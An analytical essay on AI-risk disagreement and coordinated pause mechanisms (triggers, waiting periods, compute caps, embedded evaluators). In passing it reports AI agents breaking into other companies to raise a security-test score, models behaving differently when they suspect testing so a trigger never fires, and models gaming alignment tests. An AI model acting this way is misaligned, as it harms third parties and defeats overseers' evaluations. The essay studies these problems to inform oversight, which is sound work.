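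Enough data might settle this as well. If A really believes its ratio of 1.2, thirteen such independent results would raise its estimate above 50 percent. The traditional view in statistics is that people who don't rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it and therefore agree.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed how easily shared evidence can fail to produce agreement. The traditional result assumes that everyone knows how often each kind of signal would appear in a dangerous world and in a safe one. In their model, people are a little unsure of those frequencies, so they have to learn both what the signals mean and which world they are in. With unlimited data, they learn exactly how often the alarming signal appears, but their conclusions still depend on how probable each of them thought that frequency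 was in a dangerous world and in a safe one.

Suppose that after thousands of tests, models have misbehaved in exactly 40 percent of them. A thinks this rate was equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, so A's estimate of the risk stays at 10 percent. B thinks the rate was four times as likely if catastrophe is coming, so B's estimate rises to 86 percent. More testing can't bring them together, because neither has any doubt left about the rate. They would make the same forecast for the next thousand tests and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

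Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the point with nuclear inspectors. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons program. If the inspectors found residue everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. An optimist might likewise start to doubt a safety test if every frontier model failed it.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in any version of the traditional model, adding even a vanishingly small amount of doubt about the signals can produce lasting, substantial disagreement. Each person is then almost sure that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. But agreement survives if people think extreme surprises are extremely improbable, as with a bell curve. It breaks down if they consider such surprises more likely, which seems to better describe beliefs about a technology without precedent.

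Beliefs can also converge and stay close for a long time before diverging again. At first people rely only on the broad pattern in the data, which they interpret in much the same way, but later they rely on finer details, which they interpret differently. So even if AI developers agree for a while, they may no longer agree when they have to decide whether to resume after a pause.

### Eight weeks of argument

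The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to bring together people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it in April and May 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. For eight weeks they read, forecast, wrote to one another and held video calls. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned experts 31.

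The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so their disagreement did not come from misunderstanding each other.

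The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close the gap by about 5 percent on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The figure could hardly have been much larger, because skeptics who expected a test in 2030 to bring them close to the other side would have moved already.

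The skeptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12 percent to the concerned group's 20 percent. A single result with a ratio of 5 would move them to 0.6 percent.

The best questions for one group mostly differed from the best questions for the other. Concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while skeptics cared about lethal technologies and observed cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Much of the research that would reassure or alarm one side would not change the other side's risk estimates.

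Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90 percent for the skeptics, 88 for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the skeptics in about 2450. Over a thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of some severe harm from AI, close to the concerned group's 40. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

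One commenter on the report thought the lack of movement counted heavily against the pessimists. The commenter wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. Another commenter noted that, in the concerned participants' view, survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

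The study is small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped pick the concerned group, so it is weak evidence of how a typical researcher would respond. It was published in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), but the forecasts date from spring 2023. Since then the skeptics have seen some of the demonstrations they asked for. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that later occurred. This ought to make the skeptics less sure that the world changes slowly. It doesn't settle much about extinction, because the two groups in 2023 disagreed mainly about what would happen after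 AI became powerful.

Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. Most of those disputes were over questions that the two sides could test by experiment, but they can't test predictions about the end of the world that way.

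### Advice from language models

AI systems agree with one another about the risk far more than people do. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers about the risk, with the question worded as Grace and colleagues had worded it for 1,321 researchers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

| | Language models | AI researchers |
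|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of estimates | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models also agreed about the cause. In 88 percent of answers they gave loss of control over AI, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents inside organizations and deliberate misuse. Models released after early March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones, but their estimates were no higher. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

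It would be a mistake to count this as 241 opinions. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the published survey may well have been in their training data. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' own training. If the errors of any two models have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ models are worth only as much as

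$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent judges. At 0.9, they are worth 1.1. Nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true risk, but for models trained on much of the same text it is unlikely to be small.

One pattern hints that the models' estimates contain some additional information. The estimates rose with price, from 7 percent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13 percent at the most expensive, and expensive models tend to be more capable. More capable models may have more accurate information about what such systems can do, but their estimates may also just reflect more of the pessimistic literature.

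If developers start asking AI systems how dangerous their own work is, as they already do about most other things, the answers could change their minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which tailored, evidence-based conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and finds that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. But the models in those experiments had well-established facts to present, while for catastrophic risk from AI they have mostly arguments and other people's guesses.

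Suppose that A and B in the game each move their risk estimates halfway to an adviser's estimate of 10 percent. A's estimate stays at 10 percent, while B's falls from 60 to 35 percent, below the 50 percent at which B would keep a voluntary pause. Their disagreement halves, but B was the only developer willing to pause, and now neither is. That would be a good outcome if 10 percent were correct, but the developers would have no way to tell whether it was.

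Relying on one adviser would also make the developers' errors perfectly correlated. That would remove the unilateralist's curse, but the developers could no longer catch one another's mistakes. They could get more from AI systems by asking for evidence and counterarguments than by asking for a number. Writing down their own estimates before asking would also help.

### From Anthropic's June call to September 12

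In the summer of 2026, rival developers that had rarely agreed came to endorse a slower pace within about three months. If shared evidence can bring developers together, its effect should be visible in this episode.

Anthropic published first, releasing *When AI builds itself* on June 4. In it, the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025, and warned that AI might soon design its own successors. Axios reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but would do so itself only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*.

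Some readers drew very different conclusions from the same evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cited the group's own research, which disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down".

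In mid-July, Hassabis proposed an international body, led by the United States, that could slow the whole industry if necessary. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had also broken into at least one other company, in both cases to get a higher score on a security test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

A week later, employees of the frontier companies published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,100 signatures within a day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. About three quarters of the first signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

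Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) contrasts the petition with the 2023 open letter for a pause, which Musk backed but no core staff at the leading companies supported. This time OpenAI and Anthropic supported the petition from their official accounts, and OpenAI helped with the wording. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day that preaching doom and centralizing control was more dangerous. Zuckerberg and his chief scientist presumably had access to the same internal results.

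*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of the earlier calls, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but its details still needed work.

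### Evidence, elections and money

Amodei says two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident. He admits it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe. An optimist could reply that the company noticed, stopped and told the public, as it should have. Both accounts use the same facts, but the incident could have a likelihood ratio of 5 for Amodei and hardly more than 1 for the optimist.

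Many of the employees who signed the petition also described a change of mind. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years on capability evaluations, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that she was surprised every few months however often she updated her predictions. Rank-and-file researchers have less to gain from good publicity than their employers do, but the petition leaves out people who changed their minds in the other direction.

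By mid-September, politicians had reasons to want action on AI, and companies had reasons to seem cooperative. The midterm elections were 51 days away, Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public four days earlier, and members of Congress were pleading to stay in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing caution may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support for caution would prove "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

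The commercial suspicion is older. Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale only days before its June call, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports the argument that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies would freeze their lead in place, and could bring restrictions on the cheaper Chinese models that many American businesses use. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would be good for his business in the long run. Altman's position is harder to explain by money, since on the same day he ruled out a share sale for OpenAI that year, on the grounds that the company had too much safety work to do. (A company that wants to avoid the scrutiny of a listing might give the same reason.)

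The order of events helps a little in identifying causes. Anthropic's call, Hassabis's proposal and the petition all came before the September rush in Congress, so that rush can't have caused them. It may well explain why four companies spoke on one Saturday, and it is the best available explanation for Musk's support, since he had seen the July incident like everyone else but hadn't joined the petition. Three of the four endorsements were replies to the first, so they are not independent judgments.

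John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is Aumann's condition, and creating it may be the most useful thing the petition did, since two worried developers can race just because neither knows that the other is worried. But the petition made the signers' statements common knowledge rather than their beliefs.

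The summer's agreement also didn't require anybody's risk estimates to converge. The replies that Berkowitz quotes include no probabilities. On PauseAI's list, compiled beforehand, the ranges for Amodei and Musk already overlapped almost entirely, yet until September 12 the two had taken different positions on slowing down. They endorsed a slower pace for everybody, which even A needed only a tiny push to accept. The developers with the strongest reasons to refuse had not joined. Zuckerberg was not among the four, and Berkowitz found no similar change of position in China.

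The delays that followed are better evidence of changed beliefs, though OpenAI held back its flagship model before the election. Anthropic's postponement in November is the hardest to attribute to politics or the share sale, because by then it had no election or listing to prepare for.

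## Pause triggers based on tests instead of risk estimates

The company leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 did so without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Developers could make a firmer promise in the same way, by agreeing on a trigger, an observable result that would oblige all of them to pause or slow down whatever their risk estimates. AI policy researchers call such promises if-then commitments. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, describes the approach as "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress", because nobody has to act until a model produces the agreed result.

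### Why an optimist would sign

If B pauses, A expects 90 from racing and 50 from pausing, so A won't pause today because it would expect to lose 40. But suppose A and B sign an agreement to pause only if a test shows that a model has some dangerous ability, and A thinks there is a 5 percent chance it will. A's expected loss from signing is then 0.05 × 40, or 2.

B thinks the chance is 80 percent. It expects a payoff of 50 from a mutual pause and 18 from a mutual race, so the promise is worth at least 0.8 × 32, or about 26, to B. Both can sign the same document because A expects it to go unused, while B expects to need it.

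A may lose even less than 2. Without the promise, both developers would be racing, which A values at 51. A pause that neither could leave would be worth only 1 less to A, so A would lose almost nothing from a 5 percent chance of one.

A expects to lose little by promising to pause because it is confident that the trigger won't fire, so a trigger is also a mild test of sincerity. If a developer says that a result is nearly impossible but won't promise to pause if it happens, its rivals may doubt that it believes its own forecast, though it might just expect false alarms. The expected loss from signing grows as models approach the threshold. If A came to think that the trigger had an even chance of firing, its expected loss would be 20 instead of 2, so developers who want a trigger should agree on it early.

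### When the trigger fires

Once the test result is in, it no longer matters that A thought it unlikely. A must now choose between pausing and racing alone, and it will voluntarily keep the pause only if the result has raised its risk estimate from 10 percent to its action threshold of 50 percent. That moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so A itself must consider the result nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise.

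| Likelihood ratio, in A's view | A's estimate after the result | Cost to A of keeping the pause | Expected cost to A at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 38 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 36% | 14 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A trigger that would convince A also has to be hard to meet. If A gives the result a 5 percent chance overall and a likelihood ratio of 9, it must expect the result in 25 percent of the cases where catastrophe is coming and in about 3 percent of the others. By A's own estimates, the trigger would miss three in four catastrophes. A looser trigger would miss fewer, but it would also fire more often when no catastrophe was coming, and A would find it less convincing.

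If the result doesn't convince A, something else has to keep it in the pause. A could deposit money with a third party when it signs and lose the money if it races after the trigger fires. The deposit would have to be at least 40 in the table's first row and 14 in the third. A should not mind much, since it expects to get the money back. But for a real developer, the gain from racing alone could be a large part of the company's value, and no deposit may be big enough. A law with serious penalties would then have to keep the developer in the pause.

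Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause was a trigger of this kind. The pledge was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was close to the relevant thresholds, and became much harder to keep once it might have required Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic's leaders are not optimists about the risk by industry standards, so developers can evidently abandon a trigger because they fear rivals, not only because they doubt the danger.

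Some triggers depend on what rivals do, such as a promise to pause if the others pause too. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that such a promise is not simply easier to obtain than an immediate pause, because it commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

### Dangerous abilities and automated research

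Most developers' safety frameworks already contain something like a trigger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this, evaluators might ask some novices to simulate the main steps with a model's help and others to do so without it, then compare how well the two groups do.

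A and B could agree on such a result whatever they think of the risk. But in most frameworks a developer can respond by adding safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, which is far less burdensome than pausing. That probably explains why so many developers have accepted these thresholds. The tests also concern misuse by people, so if A and B disagree about whether AI will escape human control, neither will learn much from a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

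Measures of automated AI research are more relevant to that dispute, because many people who fear a loss of control expect it to result from AI systems building their successors. Anthropic's current policy includes one such threshold, which a model would meet if it could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

That threshold may already be very near. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR may have measured the speed-up from a different starting point than the policy uses, so the finding doesn't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and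 that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both cite the assessment when arguing over whether the trigger had fired. Even if everyone agreed that it had, Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply while a careless rival was close behind.

### Incidents

Developers have already slowed down after incidents without any agreement requiring it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that, after their models misbehaved, they slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. An incident trigger would make this response automatic and extend it to companies that had no incident of their own. Amodei suggested something similar in September, when he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if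 OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had happened to them.

A real break-in is harder to dismiss as contrived than a laboratory test, but it provides evidence after some harm has been done. The company responsible also usually has most of that evidence and a strong reason to hide it.

Suppose that reporting an incident would force a pause that costs a developer 40. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 25 percent chance that it comes out anyway, and the developer must then pause and also pay a fine. Hiding the incident is worthwhile unless the fine is at least 120. If outside evaluators working inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 75 percent, a fine of about 13 would be enough to remove the incentive to hide it. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and he wants the evaluators to report them too.

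### Training compute and pretraining loss

Computing power, or compute, is attractive as a pause trigger because outsiders can count chips and estimate how much a training run used. California's frontier AI law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. A pause trigger set at 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to them.

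In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower loss means a better model. (Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way.) Developers would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Unlike compute, loss takes account of better algorithms. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

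Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but named three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

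The second drawback is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to many ordinary words. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or an ordinary improvement.

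The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work on new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

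A loss limit would also be harder for A to accept than the first trigger, because loss falls with each generation of models and A would expect to reach the limit soon. A would be relying on the developers to reach the monitoring milestone quickly and lift the limit, and an optimist and a pessimist may well disagree about where to set that milestone.

Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would help, but they worry about progress that developers discover but don't use. A company that broke the agreement after a long wait could apply all of it at once. If this stored-up progress raised the payoff from racing alone from 100 to 150, A's action threshold would rise from 50 to 67 percent, and the result that triggered the pause would need a likelihood ratio of 18, instead of 9, to keep A from leaving.

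*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes to capability research, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. This avoids much of the difficulty of measuring a single training run. Each company would log and classify its computing jobs, then publish the totals about every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In one of the paper's examples, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

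It is then hard to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way even if they disagreed about how useful each activity was. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let work that speeds up AI go uncounted. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method isn't robust enough alone, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

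### Waiting periods and Amodei's proposals

Some rules would apply to every new frontier model, even without an alarming result. Amodei has moved towards such a rule in two essays.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and help assess how it trains its models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not name a number of days or a test result that would require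 anyone to stop.

Amodei is more specific in the November essay, which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government or its licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.

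The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to distinguish the routine help that AI has given its developers for years from a model that builds its own successor with no human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if only six generations remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total.

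More detailed estimates are also modest. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence. In a post announcing the plan for reallocating compute, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a 15 percent cap on capability research.

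| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
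| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | Very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent of each other, and the group itself favors compute caps. They still suggest that the proposed waits would add much less time than the "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

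But a waiting period suits developers who disagree about the risk better than its short delays suggest. Suppose A loses 2 from each wait. A's expected loss is the same as with a trigger that has a 5 percent chance of imposing a pause in which A loses 40. But A can gain only 2 by skipping a wait, rather than 40 by skipping the pause, so a small penalty is enough to deter it. Every new frontier model also brings another wait, which gives the developers regular practice in following the rule and checking that others do, whereas a trigger for a rare disaster might not be tried until it was needed.

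Someone still has to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A delay also reduces the risk only if developers use the time productively. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic says its six-week postponement of pretraining let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a better use of the time than waiting, though the number doesn't show how many were serious.

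### Why a risk ceiling needs an agreed estimate

The AI Futures Project has also suggested limiting risk directly. The limit for each frontier company could be, say, a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, and outside assessors would judge compliance. This limit brings back the disagreement over risk estimates that test-based triggers are supposed to avoid.

Suppose a race lasts 18 months and its risk is spread evenly. A's estimate of 10 percent over the whole race is then about 0.6 percent a month, while B's estimate of 60 percent is about 5.1 percent a month. Under a ceiling of 1 percent a month, A can race at full speed and believe it is obeying the rule, while B thinks A is running about five times the permitted risk. Both accept the ceiling, but they have not agreed on anything they could observe to tell whether A has exceeded it.

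Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why a regulator would also need to know how productive safety research is. A ceiling limits the danger, but a country ahead in AI also wants to limit the delay so that a rival can't overtake it. Whether it can do both depends on that productivity, which nobody has measured.

Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator can extend it by up to 12 months, to 30 in total, before a rival catches up.

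Without better safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the developer gives all its compute to safety, so the total is roughly 17 months. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months and the regulator could not keep both promises. The regulator can keep both only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

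One policy in the scenario comes close to this minimum. The developer first uses all its compute for safety research, then carries out the development it would otherwise have done earlier. Because compute quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity that lets the developer keep both promises under this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

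The large reduction in danger comes from safety research rather than from delay. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from having a powerful AI system in the world, and this accumulates every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger system, however slowly developers take it. Slowing down without doing more safety research leaves the danger of each step unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing systems.

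The rules also differ in what a regulator must observe. It has to know which model a company's researchers are using to enforce a waiting period, and how the company uses its chips to enforce a cap on research compute. To enforce a ceiling, it has to know the probability of catastrophe. A and B could check compliance with the first two rules despite their disagreement, but neither rule guarantees any particular level of safety. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, the risk stays high after a fixed delay, whereas a true ceiling would keep holding development back.

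### What can go wrong with the tests

Suppose A and B had agreed to pause when a model could do software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. METR measures something very similar, the length of task a model completes about half the time. But in March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A could have said that the model was only halfway to the trigger, while B could have said that it might be far past it.

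The interval was so wide because the best models had nearly saturated the test. It had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long they would take people. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A new test makes it possible to measure the best models again, but it also reopens the agreement, because an optimist that signed a promise about the old tasks can object that the new ones measure something else.

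That argument is still possible with the new results. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did much better on coding, where a computer can check the answer. An optimist could argue that AI can't take over research without better judgment, while a pessimist could reply that most of the work in AI research is software engineering. To avoid this dispute, they have to agree on which tasks count before they know the scores.

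Safety frameworks also rely on tests for reassurance, which is becoming harder to get. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an online essay, points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it poses. If a model fails a hard test, it probably lacks the ability being tested. Once models pass every available test, developers can no longer give this reassurance, but the passes don't prove that the models are dangerous. Developers could agree to pause when no usable test is left. B would like that rule, but A would expect it to force a pause soon, so signing would no longer be a small concession for A.

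Another problem with behavioral tests is that a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves half the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 95 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2.5 percent of them, and a trigger set at a 5 percent misbehavior rate would almost never fire.

Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. It is therefore easier to base a trigger on what a model can do than on what it is inclined to do, even though much of A and B's disagreement is about inclination.

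### Who checks the result

A developer that judges its own models has an incentive to find that the trigger hasn't fired. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made it a poor guide to the overall risk. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was biased, since its conclusion could still have been right. But a rival that had promised to pause based on such reports would have good reason to want a second opinion.

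Outside evaluators had some access to frontier developers before the September proposals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. This access matters for a pause because a developer could otherwise pass every public test while already using a much stronger model internally.

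Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

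Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information from what it publishes, but METR may say when this has happened and whether its findings depended on the removed information. In its assessment of automated research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

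Redaction is less of a problem for a trigger than for an attempt to persuade, because rivals need only a trustworthy yes or no from the evaluator to know that they must pause. But A will keep the pause voluntarily only if the result raises its own risk estimate to 50 percent. That would take a likelihood ratio of 9, which A is unlikely to assign to evidence it can't see. The pause therefore depends more on enforcement when a developer redacts more of the evidence.

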